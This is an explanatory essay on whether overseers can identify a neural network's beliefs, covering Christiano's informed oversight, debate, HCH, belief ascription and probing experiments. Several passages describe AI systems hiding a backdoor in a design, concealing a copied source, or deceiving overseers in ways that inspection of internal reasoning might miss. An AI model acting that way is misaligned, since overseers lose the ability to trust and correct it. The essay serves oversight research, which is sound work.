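# Can a neural network's beliefs be identified and checked by an overseer who sees its training data?

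## What does it mean to trust an opaque computation?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that nobody sets by hand. A training procedure starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them step by step until the network answers a set of past cases correctly. Scientists use such networks to screen for anthrax spores and to monitor earthquakes under cities (Søgaard, *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). The predictions are often very good, but in most cases nobody can say how a particular network arrives at them. People who rely on a network therefore face the question of whether it knows things about the world that they do not, and how they could find out. This is a question for the theory of knowledge as much as for computer science. It matters in practice for AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from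 doing harm, because the people who supervise a system may come to understand its subject less well than the system does.

In *Towards formalizing universality* (January 2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raises this question with an example. He describes a computation that starts from a set of labeled images, searches over simple programs for one that predicts the labels well, and then runs that program on a new image. Most people would expect the new label to be right, even though they haven't read the program and might learn nothing from reading it.

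To make a learned predictor, someone searches for a program that answers past questions correctly, then uses it to answer new ones. The most important example is a trained neural network, for which the search is through parameter settings instead of lines of code.

The program may also be an opaque computation, which anybody can run and inspect step by step but nobody understands why it works. An expert may be unable to explain why a neural network gives a certain output for a certain input, or how its training data produced its parameters. Søgaard treats these as separate problems. To find where the difficulty comes from, he takes models that people can read and adds one property of neural networks at a time. One such model is a decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules. Anyone can follow a tree that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in another.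 If a tree has a million rules, its size alone keeps people from understanding why it gives the answers it does, although each rule is as simple as before and still easy to trace back to the data.

### What a good record proves

The user of an opaque predictor can still fall back on its accuracy record, that is, how often it was right on cases whose answers are known. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how much such a record should count. It starts from a prior, the probability that a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Together they yield the posterior, the probability that the hypothesis deserves afterwards:

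P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

Suppose that a search has produced a program for telling photographs of dogs from other photographs. Its user considers two hypotheses: the program is right 95 per cent of the time, or it is guessing and is right half the time. Most programs are useless, so the user gives the favourable hypothesis a prior of 1 per cent. The program then labels ten fresh photographs, all correctly. A 95 per cent program would manage that with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 0.6, and a guessing program with probability 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001. The evidence favours the good program by a factor of roughly 613, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into odds of about 6 to 1, a posterior of 86 per cent. Ten more correct answers take it above 99.9 per cent. (The photographs have to be fresh. A search through enough programs will always turn up one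 that fits the old cases by luck.)

At the end of this exercise the user is nearly certain that the program works but has learned nothing about why. The program might still be right 95 per cent of the time in daylight and only guess at night. If all twenty photographs show daylight scenes, the results are exactly as likely under this hypothesis as under the simple favourable one, so by Bayes' rule the odds between the two remain what they were before the test. A change between the kind of case a predictor was trained on and the kind it is later used on is called a distribution shift, and a record from before the shift may be little evidence of performance after it.

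### Facts behind the answer

Christiano argues that a computation's workings can matter as well as its answers. He is replying to his own objection that a sensible person can adopt a rule of thumb that predicts well without examining how it works. In the image example, a simple classifier may label a picture "dog" because it has detected a certain curve that is common in pictures of dogs. A far more sophisticated one may infer a good deal about the scene, starting from premises that held up on the training images. The success that gives people reason to trust the label also gives them some reason to trust these intermediate findings, which have consequences well beyond the label.

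This matters little in the dog example, but it matters when someone is going to act on a predictor's advice. In one of Christiano's examples, a system proposes a computer design containing a backdoor that would let an attacker take over the machine. The proposal may look excellent on every point the buyer knows how to check. The system used the fact that there is a backdoor in producing the design, but the description doesn't mention it. The overseer is whoever has to judge such advice, whether a person, a team, or people with AI assistance. They need the facts the advice rests on as well as the advice itself.

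Models vary enormously in how much an overseer has to find out. Linear regression, which fits a straight line or its many-dimensional equivalent to data, is at the easy end. Christiano has remarked that it probably knows nothing its user does not, even though running a regression takes much less work than choosing good coefficients by hand. The coefficients contain what the method learned from the data, and each has a plain meaning. So an overseer can know everything a model knows without being able to build an equally good one unaided. Søgaard's argument about size limits how far this applies, because a linear model with millions of coefficients is also more than anyone can take in.

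The hard case raised in discussion of Christiano's posts was the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. In 1913 Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with no university education, began sending pages of formulas to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge, mostly without proofs. Hardy later wrote in his Royal Society obituary of Ramanujan, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920*, that Ramanujan reached all his results, right or wrong, by a process of "mingled argument, intuition, and induction" that he could not coherently explain. When Hardy pressed for proofs, Ramanujan asked him to verify the results instead and, if they agreed with Hardy's own, to grant that there might be some truth in the method behind them.

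That was a good argument for much of the material, but it failed for prime numbers. Ramanujan had told Hardy that he had an expression for the number of primes below any given number, with negligible error. Hardy found that Ramanujan had reached the leading terms of the classical formulas by invalid methods, that none of his expressions was as close an approximation as he supposed, and that many of his results in this area were false. The distribution of the primes depends on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where it equals zero. Hardy traced the failure to the complex zeros, saying that Ramanujan's theory was what the theory might be if the function had none. Berndt (1994), in *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers*, likewise attributes some of the faulty reasoning to an assumption that all the zeros are real.

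The assumption does not appear in the formulas that Ramanujan sent. A reader who knew of it would have had good reason to doubt his claims about primes while accepting many of those about integrals and continued fractions. The list of verified results alone would not have given a reader that reason. Hardy was also fortunate that Edmund Landau and others had already worked out enough of the theory to expose the errors. An overseer whose predictor is ahead of everyone would have no such work to check it against.

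Christiano allows an overseer to use an intuition simply because it works. In his view, the overseer must look further when the intuition that produced the checkable theorems also supports claims that nobody can check. Even then, the overseer may infer that the process produces true statements in general, if that hypothesis had a higher prior than the hypothesis that its statements are true only where somebody can check them. That inference would have been wrong in the case of Ramanujan and the primes.

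### The informed oversight problem

These worries go back to a training problem that Christiano posed in 2016, called informed oversight. In the formal version in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a strong agent B oversees a weaker agent A. B rewards A for its output and wants the rewards to motivate A to do its honest best at what B values. This works if B's estimate of an output's value accounts for everything A could know about it, which is difficult to arrange even when B is more intelligent than A. In an early example, a system asked to write an original story copies one from an obscure book. The system's own workings contain the source, but even a much cleverer overseer might have to search every library to find it.

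Christiano argues that an overseer who refuses every output whose rationale they cannot follow will end up with a much less capable system than a less scrupulous developer, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. If the overseer instead accepts whatever has worked so far, the system may have learned something that the overseer has not, for instance that the action only looked good. Intelligence alone does not ensure that the overseer knows what the system has learned, because training has fitted the system to a great many examples, and an overseer looking at the same examples may not learn as much from them.

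In his 2019 posts, Christiano turned this into a general requirement. For any computation of limited size, there should be an overseer, only somewhat larger, whose beliefs an outside judge would always prefer to the computation's own. He called this epistemic dominance, and he mainly considered two imagined overseers.

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposes one approach, in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them said the most useful true things. Each agent is rewarded for winning, and the scheme depends on the paper's stated hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, the agents count the primes below some number. If one agent gives a false total, its count for the lower or upper half of the range must also be wrong. Its opponent points out which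 half, then which half of that half, until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge can settle that by calculation, without understanding how either agent reached its total.

The other is HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may put sub-questions to copies of the same arrangement, each containing a person who may do the same. A mathematician, for example, could answer easy questions directly and, for a hard theorem, ask for three lemmas and combine the replies. HCH is an idealisation, since nobody has unlimited copies of one person. It defines what "a person with unlimited help" would conclude, so that researchers can ask whether any computation could still contain knowledge that the arrangement would miss.

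Debate is the one that researchers have tried on people, with modest results so far. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that few laypeople know. By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, whereas hearing a single adviser argue for one answer brought no gain. The judges who read debates improved from below chance, but they were still wrong more than two times in five. Results were mixed when weaker AI models served as judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79, though the fall narrowly missed the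 usual threshold of statistical significance. These experiments test whether a judge can pick the true statement; they do not address the harder question of whether debate can bring out everything that a predictor knows.

### Following the reasoning and relying on the record

Either kind of overseer can trust a predictor by following its reasoning and judging it sound, or by relying on its accuracy record. Christiano's clear example of trust based on reasoning is an automated mathematician that outputs only proofs that a proof checker has accepted. The program's author trusts the theorems because of how the program works, and does a modest amount of testing to guard against bugs. With the image classifier, people have only the record to rely on, and most large neural networks are much closer to the classifier than to the mathematician.

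Access to the training data could help both an overseer who follows a predictor's reasoning and one who relies on its record. If a predictor works by short deductions from a few premises, an overseer might follow every deduction and still have no reason to believe the premises. With the data, the overseer can work out how probable the training cases would be if the premises were true. If they would be very probable, the premises become more credible by Bayes' rule, and the overseer can then draw conclusions from them that don't appear in the predictor's output. For an overseer relying on the record, the data show which cases it covers. For example, a score of 95 per cent on a collection of photographs doesn't show whether any were taken at night. An overseer would have to look through the collection to learn that it has no night photographs and that the predictor may be unreliable on them.

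An overseer may have every example a neural network was trained on and still not know what the network learned from them. Søgaard compares two ways a doctor might explain a cancer diagnosis: pointing to a suspicious patch on the scan, or saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had the disease. The second explanation requires knowing which earlier patients shaped the judgment, and Søgaard considers the methods for finding this out in neural networks generally unreliable. If two identical copies of a network are trained on the same data in different orders, different examples will influence them. Christiano proposed debaters who can cite individual training examples, and a version of HCH whose members can look them up, but thought neither would plausibly be enough without some further mechanism.

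## In what sense can a trained network be said to believe something?

To identify a network's beliefs, an overseer needs a rule for deciding when it believes something. We usually find out what people believe by asking them, but many networks can't answer questions, and training may have taught those that can to give answers that please people. A belief ascription is a procedure that takes a computation and returns a set of beliefs. Christiano describes several in *Towards formalizing universality*. He doesn't expect anyone to run them on a real network, but uses them to define how much an overseer would have to know.

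### Reading beliefs off a program

The simplest procedure for ascribing beliefs to a system is to take its answers at face value. If it is asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", we ascribe that belief to it. Christiano points out that this procedure would miss the beliefs of a native Spanish speaker, or of anyone who was answering dishonestly. He uses it only for the overseer, whose job is to give answers, and allows many more procedures for the computation under oversight. One of them is to infer what beliefs about hidden facts would explain the answers. If a weather program predicts rain for five neighbouring towns, the best explanation may be that it believes a front is approaching, although nobody asked about fronts.

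Another procedure infers a program's beliefs from its behavior. An interpreter gives a chess program a position, observes its move, assumes that it is trying to win, and asks what it must believe for the move to make sense. It may believe that Black wins a particular line of play, or something more general, such as that a pawn is worth three tempi (the advantage of three extra moves). The inferred beliefs depend on the assumed goal. If the program is trying to look like a human player, the same moves are evidence of what it believes a human would do. Christiano allows both interpretations.

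Another approach is to ask what would have to differ in the world for the output to differ. Christiano's example is a program that outputs 1 when given the number 113,327. If the program would have output 0 had the number been composite, then it "knows" that 113,327 is prime. If it would only probably have output 0, then it "knows" that the number is probably prime. This procedure needs no assumption about the program's goals or language. However, no possible state of affairs would make 113,327 composite, so it is hard to say what "had the number been composite" describes. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make the idea precise. An interpreter could instead test the program on other numbers, and might find that it outputs 1 for 113,327 and 0 for 113,328. That is evidence about how the program behaves in general, which is close to, but not the same as, what it would have output had 113,327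 been composite.

Finally, an interpreter can ascribe more than one set of beliefs to a single system. If a bilingual system answers the same questions differently in Spanish and in English, Christiano would ascribe a separate set of beliefs to it for each language. He would also ascribe beliefs to parts of a program. A component that arranges data in memory for quick retrieval may have beliefs about which data the program will need, whatever the program as a whole is for.

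The same issue arises for large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list several possible holders of a belief: the model with its fixed parameters, the model partway through a particular conversation, or the model while it plays a certain persona. Two conversations with the same model can start from the same question and reach different conclusions through different reasoning. An overseer who asks what "the model" believes may therefore get an answer that holds for only one of those conversations.

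### Reasonable ascription

All these procedures can attribute beliefs to a program that it doesn't have. For example, a program that outputs "yes" to every question would answer correctly when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. It would be unreasonable to take that answer at face value and say that the program believes the theorem, because it would also output "yes" if asked whether the theorem was false, and nothing about the theorem influences its output.

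A cleverer interpreter could do the same thing less visibly. With an elaborate enough codebook, the digits on a pocket calculator could stand for true statements about medicine, but all the medical knowledge would be in the codebook. Under Christiano's intuitive test, an ascription is reasonable when the computation, not the procedure for reading it, does the "hard work" of getting the answer right.

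Smolin and Wilder faced a numerical version of this problem. They represent a model's belief about a yes-or-no question by a single number between 0 and 1, and try to predict the model's responses to many different prompts from that number. If they allowed any rule to link the number to the responses, success would be trivial, because a real number has endless digits and could encode any behaviour. They therefore allow only simple rules. For instance, as the number for an event goes up, the model must become more likely to take the action that suits the event. This is about as close as anyone has come to defining a reasonable ascription, and it covers only one narrow kind of question.

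Christiano has no such rule for computations in general. He calls reasonableness the biggest source of informality in his definition and relies on the examples above to convey what he means, but they leave some important cases unsettled. He imagines a program that predicts events by simulating, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. The positions of the atoms determine what Alice is about to say, but working out her words from those positions takes a good deal of work. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the simulation, and he admits that the notion is fuzzy here. A network that predicts well using quantities that no human has named would raise the same difficulty.

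This vagueness is less of a problem for trivial programs. In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition, and whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEG believes that one format is better. Christiano was happy to let an interpreter say so, or even to say that the adding program has beliefs about which operations will please God. Beliefs that an interpreter has made up do the overseer no harm, because no sensible judge would prefer them to the overseer's own. The overseer has trouble only with beliefs that are accurate because the program did something to make them accurate.

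Lucky guesses are harmless for the same reason. Suppose one program prints that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and another prints that it is odd. One of them is right, but a judge who heard both would still side with an overseer who gave each answer a 50% chance. Christiano notes that two computations might even produce identical beliefs, one by calculating the result and the other because somebody wrote it into the code, and that a judge could trust the first but not the second.

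### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) approaches this question through radical interpretation, Donald Davidson's 1973 term for working out what someone believes and means without knowing either in advance. Davidson's interpreter had only the person's behaviour to go on. In a reply the next year, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out from those facts what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. For AI systems, Chalmers proposes a computational version that starts from a network's structure, parameters, activity, inputs, outputs and history. Lewis didn't think anybody could carry out his task, because nobody has that much information about a brain, but people do have nearly all the equivalent information about a neural network.

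One answer to the problem is interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if others can successfully interpret its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. Its best-known defender is Daniel Dennett, who called treating a system as a believer "the intentional stance". Some philosophers have argued that familiar notions like belief do not correspond neatly to the states of a neural network and that computational notions should replace them. On Dennett's view, as Tsvetkov summarises it, treating a network as a believer can still help predict and explain what it does, even if the network doesn't explicitly encode any beliefs. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave a sharper definition in 2025, which Smolin and Wilder quote. On this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well.

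This turns Christiano's chess procedure into a theory of what belief is. The theory suits opaque computations because applying it does not require understanding how they work. It also correctly implies that the program that always outputs "yes" does not believe Fermat's Last Theorem. The program would also agree that the theorem is false, which a rational believer in the theorem would not do, so treating the program as a rational believer predicts its outputs badly.

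It is less clear whether the theory implies that a thermostat has beliefs. If we suppose that a thermostat wants the room to be at 70 degrees and believes that it is now at 60, we can correctly predict that it will turn the heating on. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems far too freely, and anyone who thinks that belief requires more than a thermostat has will be inclined to agree. An interpretationist can answer that such a simple hypothesis adds nothing to an account of the switch and the wire. But then "sufficiently well" has to require more than successful prediction, and the definition gives no measure of what else it requires.

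Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief as interpretationists define belief, but only by stipulation, with no claim about what real belief is. Quasi-belief is usually enough for an overseer's purposes. For example, an overseer who needs to know about a backdoor in a computer design doesn't have to settle whether the system that designed it has a mind.

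Human beliefs are less clear-cut than people tend to assume when they object to saying that machines have beliefs. In the dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an audience member protests that language models don't have beliefs as people do. The speaker answers that a large body of research shows that the beliefs elicited from people depend on how they are asked, and that what people report does not necessarily explain their decisions. Christiano likewise thinks that different procedures would ascribe different beliefs to the same human, and he does not claim that one of them gives what the person "really" believes.

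### Belief as a state inside the network

The main alternative holds that a belief must correspond to something inside the system that represents the world and helps produce the system's behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adopt this view for language models, largely for practical reasons. They grant that on many accounts a creature can have beliefs without such an inner state. But the usual ways of inferring beliefs from behavior depend on the believer wanting something, and nobody knows whether a language model wants anything.

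The Brier score shows what they have in mind. Someone who thinks an event has probability p announces a probability x. The payment is 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it does not, so the expected payment is:

1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

The expected payment is largest when the confidence a person reports, x, equals their actual confidence, p. Someone who is 70 per cent confident expects 79 cents if they say so and 70 cents if they claim to be certain. The method gets an honest answer from anyone who wants money, but a language model cannot receive the payment, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about money if it could. However, researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them, and run it again from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person.

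Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the project of explaining AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, which are stances towards a proposition, such as belief and desire. He argues that finding the concepts a network is using will not be enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether a system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if an overseer identified the whole proposition, they would still need to know the system's attitude towards it, since a system may represent a war as something that has broken out or as something to bring about.

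Chalmers's goal for the project is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgment with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every claim q. The log would therefore have to include only the judgments that are active at the time, or the most important ones. Chalmers adds that a log might also show the system's reasons by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. He expects the project to take decades.

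An internal state needs some connection with the world to represent anything. According to Chalmers, most theories base this connection on either the information the state carries or the way the system uses it. On the information view, a state represents cats if it is active when cats are present. On the use view, it represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. The information view works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use view often leaves several possible meanings open, so theorists increasingly rely on both. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also look for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

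What a network's states are about may also depend on its surroundings. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, another planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants' thoughts are about that liquid, not water, even if their heads are just like ours inside. If the same holds for AI systems, an overseer who knows every number in a network may still not know what its states are about. The training data would help because it records what the network had contact with. Chalmers also suggests settling for descriptions that do not depend on the surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here", which would lose little for most purposes.

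### Four conditions on an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should satisfy to be treated as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a state satisfies them, the more useful it is to think of that state as a belief. Researchers usually read the state by training a probe, a small separate program that takes some of the network's internal numbers as input and outputs "true" or "false".

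**Accuracy** requires that what the probe reads be mostly correct on questions where the network ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the network performs well. This restricts testing to settled matters such as the capital of France, since nobody can mark the network right or wrong on whether humans have free will. On settled facts, "true" coincides with "accepted by most Westerners" and with "easy to verify online", so a probe could have found either of those instead. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier seen a published probe's accuracy drop from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France".

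Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring a network's beliefs to be reasonable instead of true. Whoever controls the training data could fill it with falsehoods, and the network might then draw sensible conclusions and still be wrong about nearly everything. Lewis thought that an interpreter should ascribe to a person the errors that the interpreter would have made with that person's evidence and training. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the reasonableness standard because reasonableness is much harder to test for than truth, and because true beliefs better explain success. They allow that it might be the better standard for models trained on specially prepared data. It is also the standard that an overseer with access to the training data can best apply, since the overseer can see what evidence the network had.

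A network's beliefs should be coherent, meaning that they are consistent with one another and stay the same when a statement is rephrased. A network that is confident that the cup is to the right of the dog should be equally confident that the dog is to the left of the cup. A probe that can read the network's beliefs about "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on compound sentences, such as those two joined by "and". An overseer can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the network's probabilities for even and odd should add up to one. But coherence alone proves little, because what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth.

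**Uniformity** requires that one method of reading work for every subject. If a probe can read the network's beliefs about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities, the state it has found fails this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include uniformity for the interpreter's sake. A network might keep track of truth in a different way for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but finding its beliefs on one subject wouldn't show anyone where to look for its beliefs on another. This may be the most valuable condition for an overseer, because the beliefs worth finding are on subjects where nobody has the answers needed to train a probe.

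**Use** requires the network to rely on the internal state in producing its output. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain picks the umbrella. Researchers then alter the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it reads as false. If the model now picks the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. The test is harder to apply when nobody knows what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to tell the truth, so the same change in belief could alter their behaviour in different ways.

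The accuracy condition makes this a standard for belief in particular. Zare (2026) applied the conditions to representations of emotion in language models in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, and found no direct counterpart to accuracy, because there is no fact that an emotion gets right or wrong.

### When several sets of beliefs fit

A reader of Christiano's post objected that ascribing beliefs to a network resembles the older problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The reader had shown that this inference is impossible in general, even for an interpreter who prefers the simplest explanation. If an agent may be irrational, any behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs, desires and mistakes. The interpreter has to supply their own definition of a mistake, and is then, in the reader's words, "prescribing beliefs" rather than ascribing them.

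Suppose that a system puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent but turns down a bet that wins two dollars if it rains and loses one if it does not. Somebody who cares only about the average result should accept whenever the chance of rain is above one third. Perhaps the system's real confidence is below one third and its stated figure does not reflect it. The system may instead believe the 60 per cent but dislike losing, and refusing is the right choice if losing a dollar feels more than three times as bad as winning one feels good. Or it may believe the 60 per cent, want the money and have chosen badly. The refusal is consistent with all three explanations, and further bets would help to distinguish them only if the interpreter assumed that the system's tastes and mistakes stayed the same from one bet to the next.

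Christiano's definition does not assume that there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes, as he explained in reply to a different question. An overseer has to do at least as well as the system would under every reasonable ascription of beliefs, so nobody needs to pick out the true one. In the example, the overseer must know whatever the system would know about the rain if its confidence were 60 per cent, and also whatever it would know if its confidence were below a third. Some of these ascriptions may be crazy, but Christiano expects crazy beliefs to be easier for the overseer to compete with.

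The answer is good enough for his purpose, which is to define when an overseer is better informed than a network. But it makes more depend on the word "reasonable", because the overseer has to match every additional ascription the word allows. It also does not help much in predicting what the system will do next, because that depends on the system's actual combination of beliefs and aims. A system that hates losing will behave differently tomorrow from one that expects dry weather.

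Looking inside the network can narrow the choice of explanations. If researchers found a state that satisfied the four conditions and indicated 60 per cent confidence in rain, a dislike of losing would explain the refusal better than low confidence in rain would. The reader's point would still apply to some extent, because researchers identify such a state partly by assuming the network is mostly right about settled matters. Davidson and Lewis made a similar assumption about people, known as the principle of charity, and neither thought interpretation could begin without it.

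### A lookup table with nothing inside

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised a difficulty with identifying beliefs from a system's internal reasoning. If a system is deceiving its programmers, its reasoning contains facts that its answers leave out, so an overseer who reads that reasoning could catch it. Now suppose the system is replaced with a lookup table that pairs every possible question with the answer the system would have given. The table gives the same answers and does the same damage, but it contains no plan or reasoning about how to mislead anyone. An overseer who ascribes beliefs only on the basis of internal reasoning would find nothing hidden and might declare the table safe.

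Nobody will build an AI system as one enormous table, but distillation, in which developers train one network to reproduce the answers of a more powerful one, could produce something similar. The copy may learn the harmful answers without learning the reasoning that led to them. Ordinary training could have the same result if it leaves a network with many habits that scored well and no internal account of why they did.

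The reply is to ascribe beliefs to the whole process that produced the system, not just to the finished product. Suppose somebody used a working test for primes to fill in a table, which has a 1 next to 113,327. Taken by itself, the table would contain that 1 whether or not the number was prime, so we can't say it knows the number is prime. But if the number had been composite, the test would have put a 0 there, so the knowledge belongs to the test and the table together. An interpreter who looks only at the table leaves out the test, which made the entry depend on whether the number was prime.

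Christiano's definition allows this, because it applies to any computation, including one that trains a network and then runs it. Someone who searches through enough computations may eventually find one that fools the overseer by chance, so he similarly recommends applying the requirement to the search as well as to the computation it finds.

Hubinger accepts that a definition can include the training process without much trouble. He expects difficulty in practice, because even a complete understanding of a finished network might not show that it is safe if its training remained opaque. An overseer may be able to inspect the training data, which are one part of that process. But a distilled network's training data consist largely of another system's answers, and an overseer who has those answers but no access to that system is not much better off than one who has only the table.

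## Do real networks hold the beliefs their predictions suggest?

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models to see whether ascribing beliefs to them helps predict their behaviour, as interpretationists require. Other researchers have looked for beliefs in a network's internal numbers, or have taken a network that predicts well and trained it on a related task to see whether it uses what it has apparently learned. The results are mixed, partly because a network can pass one of these tests and fail another.

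### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave the models 500 cases in each of three domains. In medicine, a model read a patient's profile from an American health survey, with details such as age, smoking and heart disease, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, where players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, it read the transcript so far and judged one of the players. In social science, it read the materials from a survey experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

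Each case came with 16 separate questions. Three were about how likely the event was, and the other 13 called for a decision. One decision was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were four choices, each worded in three ways. For example, one wording was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent. Another described missing a sick patient as nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third was a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Someone who cares only about the average result should give the same answer to all three, because saying yes gives the better average result whenever the probability is above 10 per cent.

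The single hidden number that represents a model's belief about a case, here called z, has to account for all 16 answers. For each decision, the chance that the language model says yes depends on z as follows:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β greater than 0

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each question has its own α and β, which Smolin and Wilder estimated from the answers. The language model's threshold for the decision is the value of z at which it is equally likely to say yes or no, where logit(z) = −α/β. β determines how sharply its answers change around the threshold. If the threshold is 10 per cent and z is 20 per cent, the language model says yes 69 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 92 per cent when β is 3. When the question calls for a numerical probability, the formula predicts answers scattered around z, so an observer can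 read z as a degree of belief.

The formula could easily have failed, because a model's answers about bets might have depended on one feature of the patient and its answers about screening on another. In that case, no single number would have predicted both.

To test it, Smolin and Wilder took cases they had not used for the estimates, inferred z from the three answers about likelihood, and predicted the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood. Their measures included concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order (guessing would score 0.5), and R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. Highly capable models had concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60 and 90 per cent. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general ability. Adding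 a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

A harder test was to predict answers to a kind of question that the formula had never been fitted to. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all the questions and put in the threshold τ that each instruction implies:

logit P(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ))

They fitted this to two of the three wordings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, or left out both a wording and a domain and predicted those together. For the most capable models, concordance was close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. An observer who had studied such a model only on Werewolf and social science could therefore use some of its answers about a patient to predict its other decisions about that patient. For weaker models, these predictions were much less accurate than the original ones.

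Weaker models also reacted to the wording, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other words. This is relevant to the system described earlier that puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and still refuses a favourable bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even weaker models can have a degree of belief that influences all their answers but don't convert it into decisions on a consistent scale. In the strongest models, the effect of wording largely disappeared. A single request for a probability also gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their answers together, so asking such a model what it believes is a good way to find out. However, the models had no reason to mislead anyone in these tasks, and an overseer can't always count on that.

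The beliefs also changed as the models reasoned. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate passages of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which passage the model had just written. Answers given after one passage still helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same passage as the decision.

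All this is evidence only that a model's answers are coherent. A model that predicted kidney disease from age alone might give 16 perfectly coherent answers. Smolin and Wilder's method would correctly show that the model had a degree of belief about each patient, but not that those beliefs were based only on age.

### An ideal observer's probabilities

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for beliefs inside transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a hidden Markov model, an imaginary machine with a few hidden states. At each step, the machine prints a symbol and either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with fixed probabilities. An ideal observer who knows how the machine works but sees only the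 symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state and update it by Bayes' rule after every symbol. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state.

Their simplest example is a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. It has three hidden states, according to whether a 0, a 1 or a random digit comes next. Call them "zero", "one" and "random". An observer who has just arrived gives each a probability of one third. Suppose that the machine then prints a 1. The "one" state always prints a 1 and leads to "random". The "random" state prints a 1 half the time and leads to "zero". The "zero" state never prints a 1. So the possibilities have weights of 1/3 for now being in "random" and 1/6 for now being in "zero", which become probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 when scaled to add up to one. The general rule is:

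η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of probabilities before the symbol x appears, and η′ is the list after. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of printing x and moving from one to the other. The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator (**1** is a column of ones), so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

| Digits seen | P("zero") | P("one") | P("random") | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
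|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
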